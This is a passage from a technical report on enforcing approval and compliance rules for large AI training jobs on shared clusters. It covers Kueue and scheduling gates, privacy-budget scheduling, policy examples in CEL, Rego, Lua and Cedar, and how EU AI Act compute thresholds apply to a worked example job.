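The example rule probably works best with both a gate and an admission check. The gate holds the job during the slow review, before any quota is reserved. After the manager approves the plan, the job may still wait days for 512 free accelerators, and the plan could expire in that time. Once Kueue has reserved the quota, the admission check takes seconds to look up the plan again, and it keeps checking the plan during the run.

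Clusters without Kueue can use a similar Kubernetes mechanism called a scheduling gate. This is a named condition on a pod, and the scheduler ignores the pod until all its gates are removed. Kubernetes (2022) introduced these gates because the scheduler was wasting about 20 milliseconds each time it tried to schedule a pod that could not run yet. They have been stable since version 1.30. As with Kueue's gate, they can be added only when the pod is created, but can be removed at any time and in any order (Kubernetes, *Pod Scheduling Readiness*).

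Approval software would have to remove a gate from each of the example job's 64 pods. While a pod is gated, the software can narrow the set of machines it may run on, but cannot widen it. A manager could therefore approve the job to run only in one country, and the software could add that restriction before removing the gates. A gate does not reserve machines, so they may be busy when the approval comes. Volcano, another Kubernetes scheduler, instead uses a scheduling gate to hold a pod until its queue has room.

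### How organisations use Kueue

Kueue is in ordinary commercial use. The software company Red Hat ships a version of it (Hannon, 2026, *Red Hat build of Kueue 1.3*), and the cloud provider Verda installs it on all its Kubernetes "instant clusters" (Verda, *Job queueing (Kueue)*). Both sources present it as a way to share machines between batch jobs.

Runway's account is the most detailed. Each team has a reserved queue with its own quota, and a default queue borrows whatever the teams are not using. In one example, three teams have reserved 80, 40 and 32 GPUs but are using 64, 24 and none, so the default queue can borrow 64. When a team wants its GPUs back, Kueue suspends jobs in the default queue, starting with the lowest-priority ones. Kafonek and Dorsey report that this setup raised GPU utilisation by more than 20 percentage points.

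They don't describe a compliance check, but several of their findings would affect one. Preemption can take 20 to 30 minutes, from the decision to reclaim GPUs to the start of the team's own job, partly because programs need time to shut down. The example job's program might likewise keep running for some minutes after the company withdraws approval. Reducing a team's quota does not stop jobs that are already running, so an operator who wants to end the example job has to fail its check or stop it by hand.

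Runway also found that an admitted job does not always run, because Kueue counts quota without checking individual machines. If the quotas add up to more than the cluster contains, or if programs outside Kueue occupy some GPUs, Kueue can admit a job that the Kubernetes scheduler cannot place. Runway now blocks any configuration change that would reserve more than its fixed capacity. An auditor can therefore treat Kueue's admission record as evidence that a job passed its checks, but not that it ran.

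### Privacy budgets as a condition for running

Budget support is also still on Kueue's list of long-term goals. Luo, Pan and colleagues (2021) had already built a scheduler that enforces a privacy budget, described in *Privacy Budget Scheduling*. The budget limits how much a company's models, taken together, reveal about the people in their training data. The company chooses the limit, but it works like a legal cap on cumulative use because no further job may train on that data once the budget is used up.

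The limit comes from differential privacy, which adds random noise to a computation so that its result depends very little on any one record. A computation Q satisfies (ε, δ)-differential privacy if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one row and any set of results S,

P(Q(D) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε · P(Q(D′) ∈ S) + δ.

A smaller ε gives stronger protection. With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0, adding a record can make a result at most about 10.5% more likely. Privacy losses accumulate when models are trained on the same data. In the simplest accounting, two models with ε = 1 and ε = 2 together have ε = 3. A company can therefore set a total ε for the data and subtract each model's ε from it.

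PrivateKube, the system that Luo and colleagues built, extends Kubernetes to do this subtraction. It divides the data into blocks, for example one for each day, and gives each block its own budget. A job submits a claim that names the blocks it needs and the ε it wants from each. The job then goes through these steps:

1. Before it reads any data, the job asks PrivateKube to allocate the budget. It receives the full amount from every block or nothing at all.
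2. If the allocation fails, the step that downloads the data never starts.
3. After training, and before it publishes the model, the job asks PrivateKube to mark the budget as consumed.
4. If the job fails or stops early, PrivateKube returns the part that it has not consumed.

Separating allocation from consumption would also suit a plan with an allowance of accelerator-hours, because the system would return the hours allocated to a job that never started.

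Unlike an accelerator, privacy budget can't be reused after a job consumes it. If the scheduler served jobs in order of arrival, a few large early jobs could use up a block's entire budget. Luo and colleagues therefore release the budget gradually. Each of the first N jobs that request a block unlocks 1/N of that block's budget. The scheduler ranks waiting jobs by the largest fraction each requests of any one block's budget, and serves the job with the smallest such fraction first.

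Their worked example has two blocks, and each arriving job unlocks 1 unit in both. Job 1 needs 0.5 from the first block and 1.5 from the second, so it waits. Job 2 arrives needing 1 from each and goes first because its largest request is smaller than job 1's. Job 3 arrives needing 1.5 from the first block and 1 from the second. Its largest request ties with job 1's, so the scheduler chooses job 1, whose other request is smaller. That leaves only 0.5 unlocked in the second block, so job 3 waits.

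In a simulation with one block, three quarters of the jobs each needed 1% of the budget and the rest each needed 10%. Serving jobs in order of arrival granted 28 of them, while the new method granted up to 100. One hundred small jobs use up the whole budget, so the method reached 100 only by granting no large jobs. The job count therefore overstates the method's value to a team that needs one large model.

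A more realistic test used 43.4 million Amazon reviews from 3.7 million users. About 300 jobs arrived each day for 50 days, some training models and others computing statistics. When the system protected single reviews, it granted about 13,800 jobs, up to 67% more than when it took jobs in order of arrival. When it protected everything a user had written, each job needed more budget and data, and the system granted about 6,700 jobs, 17% more than in order of arrival.

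Luo and colleagues assume that programmers using PrivateKube are honest, and that their jobs won't read the data after a refusal or use more budget than they received. The system keeps accurate accounts for people who want to comply, but it would not stop someone who ignored its decisions.

Later work changed the scheduler's goal or applied the budget in a different setting. *DPack* (Tholoniat, Cidon and colleagues, 2022) tries to run as many jobs as possible instead of dividing the budget fairly. It scheduled 1.3 to 1.7 times as many jobs on a workload modelled on records from an Alibaba cluster, but served only 60% of the jobs that asked for no more than their fair share, compared with 90% under the 2021 method. *DPBalance* (2024) weighs both goals for federated learning, in which the training data stays on many separate devices, and includes a proof that the two goals conflict under practical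 conditions.

Küchler, Opel and colleagues (2023), in *Cohere*, argued that a cluster's scheduler is the wrong place to track the privacy budget, because companies often have a separate scheduler for each cluster, though all the clusters can access the same data. They track the budget in the layer that controls access to the data. In their tests, this system, which also calculates privacy losses more precisely, got 6.4 to 28 times as much use out of the budget as earlier methods. Their objection also applies to an allowance of accelerator-hours, since a team with access to two clusters could use the same allowance twice unless both clusters use one shared record.

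The idea has since come closest to wide use in web browsers. *Big Bird* (Tholoniat, Chen and colleagues, 2025) presents a budget manager for a proposed web standard that measures advertising without tracking individuals. The paper proves that separate budgets for each advertiser do not give the promised protection, even if the advertisers never cooperate. A single shared budget does, but an attacker could exhaust it by registering many websites, so the system ties use of the budget to users' actual actions. The draft standard, which was under wide review as of August 2026, adopted this method. A team on a shared cluster could similarly exhaust a common budget by submitting many small jobs, although the operator would know which team it was.

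## The languages policies are written in

Wherever a check runs, someone has to write the rule in a form that software can evaluate. A policy is in effect a function that takes four inputs and returns a decision:

decision = P(job, submitter, cluster state, outside data)

For the example job, the first input contains the request for 512 accelerators, the ten-day limit and the plan identifier. The submitter is the engineer, identified by name and team. The cluster state includes the engineer's other jobs, and the outside data include the company's register of approved plans. The decision is to allow, change, hold or refuse the job.

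A policy that depends only on these inputs always gives the same answer for the same inputs. An auditor can therefore rerun a check a year later if the operator has kept every input, including the register as it stood on the day of the original check.

### XACML, the older standard

The standards body OASIS ratified the first version of XACML, the eXtensible Access Control Markup Language, in 2003. An XACML rule compares attributes of the person, the resource, the action and the environment, and returns Permit or Deny. The decision point can also return NotApplicable if no rule covers the request, or Indeterminate if it cannot evaluate a rule. A missing attribute can cause an Indeterminate result. Newer languages treat missing data in very different ways.

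An XACML policy can also attach an obligation to its answer. For the example job, it could permit the run only if the enforcement point first writes the plan identifier to the audit log. OASIS published a draft of version 4.0 in February 2026, along with an equivalent format in JSON, the data format most cloud software uses. Neither Kubernetes nor Slurm evaluates XACML itself, so an operator would have to connect a separate decision point.

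### The example rule in CEL

Each program in CEL, the language built into Kubernetes, is a single expression that produces a single value. This is the main part of a policy for the example rule:

```yaml
spec:
  matchConstraints:
    resourceRules:
    - apiGroups: ["batch"]
      apiVersions: ["v1"]
      operations: ["CREATE", "UPDATE"]
      resources: ["jobs"]
  variables:
  - name: perPod
    expression: >-
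      object.spec.template.spec.containers.map(c,
      quantity(c.?resources.?limits[?'nvidia.com/gpu'].orValue('0')).asInteger()).sum()
  - name: large
    expression: "variables.perPod * object.spec.parallelism > 256"
  - name: plan
    expression: "object.metadata.?labels[?'example.com/plan-id'].orValue('')"
  validations:
  - expression: "!variables.large || has(object.spec.activeDeadlineSeconds)"
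    message: "Jobs above 256 accelerators need a time limit."
  - expression: "!variables.large || variables.plan != ''"
    message: "Jobs above 256 accelerators need a plan identifier."
```

- The `matchConstraints` block applies the policy whenever someone creates or modifies a standard Kubernetes job.
- `perPod` goes through the containers (packaged programs) in one pod, reads how many NVIDIA GPUs each requests, and adds the numbers up. The question marks and `orValue('0')` supply a zero for a container that requests none.
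- `large` multiplies that sum by the number of pods that run at once. For the example job, 8 × 64 is 512, so `large` is true.
- `plan` reads the identifier from a label on the job, or gives empty text if there is no such label.
- Each validation has to be true for the job to pass. The symbol `!` means "not" and `||` means "or", so the first one requires that the job is not large or has a time limit.
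- The API server shows the user the `message` of a validation that fails.

Kubernetes warns against using `has()` to check whether a label exists, because `has()` is for fields with fixed names. The policy above instead looks the label up with a fallback value.

### The example rule in Rego

Open Policy Agent (OPA) is an open-source decision point that any software can query. Its policies are in Rego, a language that, according to Open Policy Agent's *Policy Language*, extends the database query language Datalog to nested documents such as JSON. On Kubernetes, operators often run Rego through Gatekeeper, a webhook built on OPA. The same rule for Gatekeeper looks like this:

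```rego
package largejobs

job := input.review.object

per_pod := sum([n |
    some c in job.spec.template.spec.containers
    n := to_number(c.resources.limits["nvidia.com/gpu"])
])

large if per_pod * job.spec.parallelism > 256

violation contains {"msg": "Jobs above 256 accelerators need a time limit."} if {
    large
    not job.spec.activeDeadlineSeconds
}

violation contains {"msg": "Jobs above 256 accelerators need a plan identifier."} if {
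    large
    object.get(job.metadata, ["labels", "example.com/plan-id"], "") == ""
}
```

- `package` names the policy, and `job` is a short name for the object in the request.
- `per_pod` builds a list of GPU counts, one for each container, and adds them up. A container that requests no GPUs drops out of the list.
- `large` is true if the total is above 256.
- Each `violation` rule adds a message to a set when every line in its braces is true. Gatekeeper refuses the job if the set contains anything.
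- `object.get` returns empty text if the label is missing, so the last rule catches both a missing identifier and an empty one.

The CEL policy describes the jobs that may pass, while the Rego policy describes the ones that may not, so they handle missing data differently. In Rego, an expression that refers to an undefined value is itself undefined, even if it is a "not equal" comparison. A careless Rego policy can therefore fail open without any outage. If someone misspells `parallelism`, for example, `large` has no value, neither violation applies, and every job gets through. The same mistake in CEL causes an error, and by default the API server refuses the request.

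### The example rule in Slurm's Lua

Lua is a small general-purpose programming language. As a job_submit script, the rule looks like this:

```lua
function slurm_job_submit(job, partitions, uid)
  local other = (job.tres_per_node or "") .. (job.tres_per_socket or "")
                .. (job.tres_per_task or "")
  if string.find(other, "gpu") then
    slurm.log_user("Please give the total number of GPUs with --gpus.")
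    return slurm.ERROR
  end
  local gpus = 0
  for n in string.gmatch(job.tres_per_job or "", "gpu[^,]*:(%d+)") do
    gpus = gpus + tonumber(n)
  end
  if gpus > 256 then
    if job.time_limit >= slurm.NO_VAL then
      slurm.log_user("Jobs above 256 accelerators need a time limit.")
      return slurm.ERROR
    end
    if not string.match(job.comment or "", "plan=%S+") then
      slurm.log_user("Jobs above 256 accelerators need a plan identifier.")
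      return slurm.ERROR
    end
  end
  return slurm.SUCCESS
end
```

- The function receives the job, the available partitions (Slurm's queues) and the user's number.
- `other` joins the three fields in which a user can request GPUs per node, socket or task. To keep the script short, it rejects such requests and asks for a total.
- The loop finds each number of GPUs in the job's total request and adds it to `gpus`. A user can request two GPU models at once, so there may be more than one number.
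- Slurm represents "not set" and "unlimited" with the two largest values that the time field can hold. `slurm.NO_VAL` is the smaller of them, so one comparison catches both.
- The last test looks in the job's comment for text such as `plan=FT-0412`.
- `log_user` sends the engineer a message, `ERROR` rejects the job and `SUCCESS` accepts it.

The operator would need equivalent tests in Slurm's companion function for modified jobs, and another test for whole-machine requests, which can include every GPU on a machine without giving a number. The Kubernetes versions have a similar gap because they count only a pod's ordinary containers, so an engineer could run the training program in an "init" container, which Kubernetes starts before the others. A Kubernetes sample policy against privileged containers also covers init containers, and the example rule should too. In all three languages, a time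 limit of thirty years would satisfy the rule as written, so the operator should also set a maximum.

### Checking that the plan is still approved

All three versions check only that an identifier is present. An engineer could pass them by typing any text or by reusing a plan that the company has withdrawn. The policy needs outside data to check whether a plan is approved.

In CEL, those data have to be in a parameter object in the cluster. If the operator keeps the approved identifiers in a ConfigMap, a simple Kubernetes object for storing text entries, one more validation is enough:

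```yaml
- expression: "!variables.large || variables.plan in params.data"
  message: "This plan is not on the approved list."
```

The whole list of plans has to be in one object. If a binding matches several parameter objects, Kubernetes evaluates the policy once for each of them and requires every result to pass. If the plans were split between two ConfigMaps, every plan would be missing from one of them, and the policy would refuse every large job.

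A Slurm script can read the list from a local file. Rego has more options. Open Policy Agent's *External Data* describes five ways to supply outside data, and they differ in how soon OPA would learn that the company has withdrawn a plan:

| Method | How the plan's status reaches OPA | When OPA sees a withdrawal |
|---|---|---|
| Login token | The login system includes it in the user's signed token | When the user next logs in |
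| Request | The software that queries OPA includes it in the query | When that software updates its own copy |
| Bundle | OPA regularly downloads policies and data together | After at most seven minutes, if the server copies the register every five minutes and OPA downloads every two |
| Push | A separate program sends each change to OPA | When that program sends the change |
| Pull | The policy queries the register during the decision | Immediately, if the register responds |

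A bundle seems good enough for the example rule, because plans change rarely and a seven-minute delay matters little for a ten-day job. The bundle also keeps the rule and the list consistent, because they arrive together.

Pulling the data gives the freshest answer but depends on the network. Rego's function for this, `http.send`, has a default timeout of five seconds and does not retry unless the author asks it to. According to Open Policy Agent's *HTTP*, a failed call normally gives an undefined result. These two ways of writing the check then behave differently, where `plan_url` stands for the address of the plan's entry in the register:

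```rego
# Lets the job through if the register is down
violation contains {"msg": "Plan not approved."} if {
    large
    answer := http.send({"method": "GET", "url": plan_url})
    answer.body.status != "approved"
}

# Refuses the job if the register is down
approved if {
    answer := http.send({"method": "GET", "url": plan_url})
    answer.body.status == "approved"
}
violation contains {"msg": "Plan not approved."} if {
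    large
    not approved
}
```

While the register is working, both versions refuse a job whose plan the company has withdrawn. During an outage, the first version has no answer to compare, so it reports no violation. The second requires evidence of approval, which is safer for any Rego rule that depends on outside data.

A policy should not use `http.send` to change anything, such as subtracting 122,880 accelerator-hours from a plan's allowance. OPA may reuse a stored response to an identical request, so a second subtraction of the same amount from the same plan might never reach the register.

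The `http.send` function also lets policy authors reach whatever the decision point can reach on the network. GitLab's *Minder does not sandbox http.send in Rego programs* describes a flaw of this kind in Minder, a security tool that runs Rego policies. Minder's users could fetch pages that only the Minder server should have been able to see.

Gatekeeper's *External Data* describes a more restricted function, `external_data`, which can contact only services that an administrator has registered. Gatekeeper stores responses for three minutes by default, so a withdrawn plan could still pass the check for that long.

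Rego policies can also use the cluster's state. A Gatekeeper template from Contour, a project that manages web traffic into clusters, compares each new object with copies of the existing ones and rejects duplicate web addresses. An operator could add up an engineer's running jobs the same way and catch someone who splits the 512-accelerator job into two of 256, which the CEL policy would miss. But the copies may be slightly out of date, so two jobs submitted at the same moment might both pass.

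### Kyverno and Cedar

Kyverno is a policy engine made for Kubernetes. Its policies are Kubernetes objects, and newer policy types use CEL for the conditions. Like Gatekeeper, it runs as a webhook, and it can refuse or edit requests. *validatingpolicy v1*, a published copy of one of its schemas, includes a mode for plain JSON, so Kyverno can also evaluate data from outside Kubernetes.

An example in Apptio's *Kyverno and Kubecost* comes close to plan approval. It combines Kyverno with Kubecost, a tool that estimates a workload's cost. When a user submits a workload that would cost $78.68 a month and the team has only $45.43 left, Kyverno rejects it with a message to seek approval or request an exception. An AI operator could apply the same pattern to accelerator-hours.

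Cedar is an open-source language and engine for access control from Amazon's cloud business, AWS. Part of the example rule in Cedar could look like this:

```
forbid (principal, action == Action::"submit", resource)
when { resource.accelerators > 256 && !(resource has planId) };
```

Cedar can use only the data the calling software passes to it, and it returns only "allow" or "deny". The operator would have to write the code that calculates the accelerator count and looks up the plan. These limits keep Cedar's policies simple enough for software to analyse exhaustively.

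### Time limits, tests and proofs

A policy that never finishes can be worse than one that gives the wrong answer, because it can hold up every other job. CEL and Rego both leave out the features that would let a policy run forever. Open Policy Agent's *rego_recursion_error* explains that Rego bans `while` loops and rules that refer to themselves because evaluation should always end. A Lua or Python script can loop forever, and in Slurm the controller would hold its locks the whole time.

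A policy that is certain to finish can still be slow. A Rego rule that compares each of 10,000 jobs with every other makes about 100 million comparisons. CEL therefore also has a budget. Kubernetes measures the work an expression does in units that do not depend on the hardware or its load. A simple comparison counts as one unit, and creating a list counts as at least 40. *Apply cost constraints to ValidatingAdmissionPolicy*, the Kubernetes code change on GitHub that introduced these budgets for admission policies, set a limit of one million units for each expression and a separate limit for the whole policy. Exceeding either limit causes an error, so the failure policy determines whether the job is admitted.

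The languages also differ in how they change a job. CEL has a separate policy type for this, while a Lua or Python script can assign a new value directly. As of version 3.18, Gatekeeper does not let Rego edit objects. Operators use separate "Assign" objects instead, which can fill in only text fields when the new value comes from an outside service. Kubernetes stores a job's time limit as a number, so Gatekeeper could not look up the limit in an approved plan and add it to the job.

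Rego has the most convenient testing of the three languages in the examples. A test can replace the input or the stored data using the keyword `with`, as Styra's *Rego Cheat Sheet* shows. For the example rule, one useful test would check that a job of exactly 256 accelerators passes without a plan, and another that a job of 264 (33 pods of eight) does not. A third could simulate an outage of the register.

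When an author saves a CEL policy, Kubernetes rejects it if it contains syntax errors. Kubernetes also checks for misspelled fields, but it only warns about them, and the policy still takes effect. It skips this check for custom job types, so a misspelled field in a policy for PyTorchJob would produce no warning. It is safer to try such a policy in audit mode first.

A proof covers every possible request, while tests cover only the cases someone thought of. Cedar's designers kept the language small to make proofs practical. Software can translate a set of Cedar policies into logical formulas and check whether they allow any job above 256 accelerators without a plan. It either proves that they allow no such job or produces an example of one. Neither Kubernetes nor OPA comes with a comparable tool. A proof still assumes that the inputs are true, so it would not reveal that an engineer had attached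 a genuine plan to a different program.

| Language | Sure to finish? | Outside data | Can it change a job? | Testing and proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CEL in Kubernetes | Yes, with a cost budget | Parameter objects in the cluster | Yes, with a separate policy type | Field warnings and audit mode |
| Rego in Gatekeeper | Yes, but a network call can delay it | Registered services and copies of cluster objects | Not in Rego itself | Unit tests with substitute data |
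| Kyverno | Yes for conditions in CEL | Cluster objects and outside services | Yes | Command-line test tool |
| Cedar | Yes | Only what the caller supplies | No | Automated proofs about a policy set |
| Lua or Python | No | Anything the script can reach | Yes | Ordinary software tests |

### When policies disagree

An operator may have dozens of policies from different teams, and some will conflict over the same job. XACML lets the policy author choose a "combining algorithm" for each group of rules. One denies the request unless some rule permits it, and another permits it unless some rule denies it.

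Kubernetes always requires a request to pass every CEL policy that applies to it. If the example policy refuses all large jobs without a plan, nobody can let one in by adding another policy. The disadvantage is that any exception has to go into the original policy or its binding. Cedar gives a similar guarantee, because one matching `forbid` rule overrides any number of `permit` rules.

In Rego, the policy's author decides how rules combine. If a policy has several `violation` rules, triggering any one of them is enough to refuse a job. But if two rules define the same value differently, such as a maximum of 256 accelerators and a maximum of 512, Open Policy Agent (OPA) reports an error, which its *OPA Errors Guide* lists as a conflict. Gatekeeper applies edits to the same object in alphabetical order of the edits' names, so if two edits set the same field, renaming one can change the result.

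When Run:ai policies conflict, the one with the widest scope takes precedence for security and compute fields, and the one with the narrowest scope takes precedence for simple rules on other fields. Defaults also come from the policy with the narrowest scope. If the default time limit is one day for the cluster and ten days for the project, a job in that project gets ten days unless the engineer changes it.

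Under the order of precedence that NVIDIA describes for Run:ai, a cluster-wide rule can override a stricter one set by a local administrator. If the cluster allows up to 512 GPUs and a project administrator sets a limit of 256, the cluster's limit of 512 would apply. In Kubernetes, the job would have to satisfy both limits.

Run:ai also comes with built-in system policies, which an administrator can override at any scope. One of them blocks "privileged" containers, which have full access to the machine they run on. A project administrator could lift that restriction for one project. An operator who wants it to hold everywhere should probably set it again as a cluster-wide rule.

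### Who maintains the languages

A compliance rule may have to work for many years, so it matters whether anyone still maintains the language. Kubernetes develops its CEL support along with the API server. OPA's creators announced on 20 August 2025, in *Note from Teemu, Tim, and Torin to the Open Policy Agent community* (Open Policy Agent, 2025), that they had joined Apple, along with many of their colleagues from Styra, the company that had led OPA's development. They wrote that the licence, governance and list of maintainers would stay the same and that monthly releases would continue.

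Releases have continued since then. NewReleases' *github open-policy-agent/opa v1.18.2* records a July 2026 release. Repo1's *Update gatekeeper*, from a US military software repository, shows that Gatekeeper had reached version 3.23 by late August. Some commentators still advised users to consider alternatives, and Cloud Native Now's *Apple Buys Styra Brains, OPA Remains Open* listed Cedar among them.

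The company Nirmata created Kyverno and donated it in 2020 to the Cloud Native Computing Foundation (CNCF), which also hosts Kubernetes and OPA. According to CNCF's *Extending Kubernetes policy enforcement to runtime security for AI workloads* (2026), Kyverno has since "graduated", the foundation's term for projects it considers stable and widely adopted.

### Separating verification from enforcement

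Each of these tools has its own format, so organisations that share data, models or machines may have to write the same rule several times. Kassem, Cansiz and colleagues (2025) propose a common layer of policy templates in *A Technical Policy Blueprint for Trustworthy Decentralized AI*. Experts in a field would jointly write and test the templates in an existing language such as Rego or XACML, and each organisation would adopt the ones it needs.

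Their design also divides the work differently. In the usual arrangement, the enforcement point asks the decision point about each request. In the blueprint, the user obtains the decision first and brings it along. Applied to the example job, the steps would be:

1. The engineer collects the evidence that the policy requires, such as the manager's signature on the plan.
2. The engineer sends the evidence to a policy engine, which checks it against the policy.
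3. The engine issues a "capability package", which states that this engineer may run this job on up to 512 accelerators for ten days.
4. The engineer submits the job with the package. The cluster's "guardian", its enforcement point, checks that the right policy issued the package and lets the job in.

The guardian, the software that guards the data, never evaluates the policy, so the company can change what counts as sufficient evidence without modifying the guardian. In the paper's main example, a hospital requires signatures and a fee before anyone can download its data. It later also requires that the data go only to a trusted execution environment, a protected area of a processor that the machine's owner cannot read. To add this requirement, the hospital updates its policy but not the guardian.

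This arrangement would avoid some of the problems with outside data. The guardian would not need access to the plan register, and an outage of the policy engine would not affect engineers who already have their packages. But a package may still work after the company has withdrawn the plan. To prevent this, packages would need short expiry times, or the guardian would need a list of cancelled packages, which is also outside data.

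Kassem and colleagues also suggest running policies inside trusted execution environments and recording the results on a ledger that all the participants share, because otherwise the participants would have to trust whichever organisation runs the policy engine. A company that checks jobs on its own cluster has little use for this, because it already trusts its own policy engine. The design would be more useful where a cloud provider, its customer and a regulator all need to rely on the same decision.

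## Turning legal and company rules into checks

A policy language can compare numbers and look up records, but legislators write laws for people to interpret. Before an operator can apply a legal rule to a job, someone has to match the rule's terms to fields the software can read and decide which questions still need a person. For AI jobs, the rules mostly concern how much computation the training uses, who the customer is, where the data and machines are, and what safety commitments the developer has made.

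The EU and US guidance described below, issued between May 2025 and May 2026, concerns companies that develop models, export chips or supply computing services. It largely leaves the method of compliance to them and does not require a scheduler to check anything. A check at the scheduler is one way for such a company to find out in time that a duty applies.

### Compute thresholds in the EU

The EU's AI Act places duties on the "provider" of a general-purpose AI model. The provider is the company that develops the model, or has someone else develop it, and puts it on the EU market under its own name, wherever the company is based. A cloud company that only rents out machines is not the provider of its customers' models.

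A company that keeps a model in-house may still have these duties, as Andrš (2026) points out in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a model can count as on the market if a company uses it for internal processes that are essential to providing a service to others.

The guidelines use three amounts of computation:

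- **10^23 FLOP.** A model above this figure that can generate text, speech, images or video normally counts as general-purpose. Its provider has to keep technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Some open-source models are exempt from the documentation duty.
- **One third of the original model's training compute.** A company that modifies someone else's general-purpose model normally becomes a provider itself if the modification takes more computation than this.
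- **10^25 FLOP.** Above this figure, the Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk". The provider also has to evaluate the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it against cyberattacks.

The 10^25 figure is in the Act itself. The other two are indicative criteria from the Commission's guidelines. The Commission bases its enforcement on these guidelines, but only the EU's Court of Justice can give a binding interpretation of the Act.

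The duties have applied since 2 August 2025, although models already on the market then have until August 2027 to comply. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine providers (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. *AI Act* (European Parliament Research, 2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, records a 2026 amendment that postponed deadlines for high-risk AI systems. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026), a survey from September, lists the 10^25 threshold as in force and a US executive order with a reporting threshold of 10^26 FLOP as revoked, so any US threshold now has to come from another law, such as a state's.

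### How much computation the example job performs

The Commission lets providers choose how to estimate training compute, as long as they expect the estimate to be accurate within 30%. One of its two suggested methods suits a scheduler because it starts from the hardware:

C = N × L × H × U

N is the number of accelerators, L is the time in seconds, H is the peak speed of one accelerator in FLOP per second, and U is utilisation, the average share of that peak that the job achieves. In one of its own examples, the Commission uses a peak of 989 trillion FLOP per second for NVIDIA's H100. With that speed and 40% utilisation, the example job performs

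512 × 864,000 × (989 × 10^12) × 0.4 ≈ 1.75 × 10^23 FLOP.

The job description gives N and an upper limit for L, and the operator's hardware records give H. Nobody knows U before the job runs, but it cannot exceed 1, so setting it to 1 gives a ceiling of about 4.4 × 10^23 FLOP.

The ceiling also depends on the accelerator's number format. Many accelerators run faster with less precise numbers, and the Commission counts every operation equally, whatever its precision. If a job can double its speed by switching format, its ceiling doubles too. A cautious check would use the accelerator's peak speed in its fastest supported format.

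The table compares the example job with the EU figures. For a modified model of known size, it assumes that the original took 6 × 10^23 FLOP to train.

| EU figure | Amount (FLOP) | Expected computation, 1.75 × 10^23 | Ceiling, 4.4 × 10^23 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General-purpose model | 10^23 | Above | Above |
| Modified model, original took 6 × 10^23 | 2 × 10^23 | Below | Above |
| Modified model, original's compute unknown, no systemic risk | 3.3 × 10^22 | Above | Above |
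| Modified model, original's compute unknown, systemic risk | 3.3 × 10^24 | Below | Below |
| Systemic risk | 10^25 | 1.75% of the figure | 4.4% of the figure |

The two rows for unknown originals come from a fallback in the guidelines. If the company modifying a model does not know and cannot estimate how much computation the original took, it uses one third of 10^25 for a model with systemic risk and one third of 10^23 for any other. The example job would exceed the smaller amount on its second day.

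The European Commission's *General FAQ* notes that most fine-tuning uses much less than a third of the original model's training compute. The example job is unusually large, and small models take little computation to train. To justify the 10^23 figure, the Commission estimated the training compute of eight models with 0.6 to 3.8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model). The example job would exceed the one-third threshold for seven of them. If the original model was trained with 10^25 FLOP, the job would use about one nineteenth of the computation needed to make the company a provider.

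The calculation is different if the company fine-tunes its own model. The Commission treats all later development by the same provider as part of the original model, so the computation for each stage counts toward one total. If the company has already used 9.9 × 10^24 FLOP on the model, the example job takes the total past 10^25 FLOP, even though the job is less than 2% of that figure. A check based only on the job's size would miss this. The check also needs to include which model the job starts from, who developed it, and how much computation has already gone into it.

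A threshold check can therefore clear a job automatically if the starting total plus the job's ceiling is below the threshold, because the job cannot cross it. If the ceiling is above the threshold but the expected computation is below it, as in the second row of the table, someone has to judge whether the estimate is good enough. With a 30% error, an estimate of 1.75 × 10^23 could turn out to be 2.3 × 10^23, above that row's limit of 2 × 10^23.

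The check also cannot determine whether a model is general-purpose. A model that can only transcribe speech is not general-purpose even if it took 10^24 FLOP to train, and a very capable model trained with less than 10^23 FLOP might be. A provider can argue to the Commission that its model poses no systemic risk even though its training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP.

A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of a model meeting the 10^25 threshold, or of it becoming known that the model will meet it, but does not have to wait for permission. The Commission expects providers to estimate the total computation before a large pre-training run, the main run that gives a model its general abilities, and to keep monitoring their use if the estimate is below the threshold. If a job might cross the threshold, the natural response is for the scheduler to hold it until someone confirms that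 the company has dealt with the notification, since refusing it permanently would go further than the law.

### Which jobs count

All the existing threshold regimes that Ansari compares count training compute and do not address inference, the use of a finished model to produce answers. If the company serves its model on 512 accelerators for a year at 40% utilisation, it uses about 6.4 × 10^24 FLOP, some 36 times as much as the fine-tuning job, but none of this counts towards the model's total.

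Ansari argues that this leaves a growing gap, because a developer can get better results from a model by using more computation for each answer. In one of the paper's examples, which uses hypothetical numbers, a model trained with 10^24 FLOP matches one trained with 10^26 by making repeated attempts or reasoning for longer. A threshold check could therefore miss a very capable system.

Not all inference is exempt, however. If a company uses a model to write private training data, the Commission counts the computation towards the total of the model trained on that data. This includes data that the company discards. If it generates 100 samples and keeps the best 10, the computation for all 100 counts. The scheduler therefore needs to know what a job is for, because the same program on the same machines can count or not:

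| Purpose of the job | Counts towards 10^25? |
|---|---|
| Pre-training or fine-tuning the model | Yes |
| Generating private data to train the model | Yes, including discarded data |
| Generating training data that is publicly accessible | No |
| Evaluating the model or testing it for weaknesses | No |
| Experiments that only teach the developers something | No |
| Training a separate model that scores the model's answers | No |
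| Serving the finished model to users | No |

The hardware method can overstate the total even within a training job. Some programs save memory by discarding intermediate results and recalculating them later. The Commission does not require providers to count this repeated work, but an accelerator's utilisation figure may include it.

An operator could add a "purpose" field to each job and refuse any large job where the field is empty. The check would still depend on users answering honestly. Treating an unclear purpose as training is safer, although it makes the training total too high.

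### Ten jobs below the limit

Suppose a company trains one model in ten consecutive jobs, each continuing from the last checkpoint. Each job uses 3,000 accelerators for ten days, which at 40% utilisation is about 1.03 × 10^24 FLOP. An operator who refuses any single job above 10^25 FLOP would allow all ten, even though their total of about 1.03 × 10^25 FLOP exceeds that limit.

Developers often split long runs to change the data, recover from faults or fit around other work, so a split run is not necessarily an attempt at evasion. The operator has to keep a running total across the parts to detect when the run crosses a threshold.

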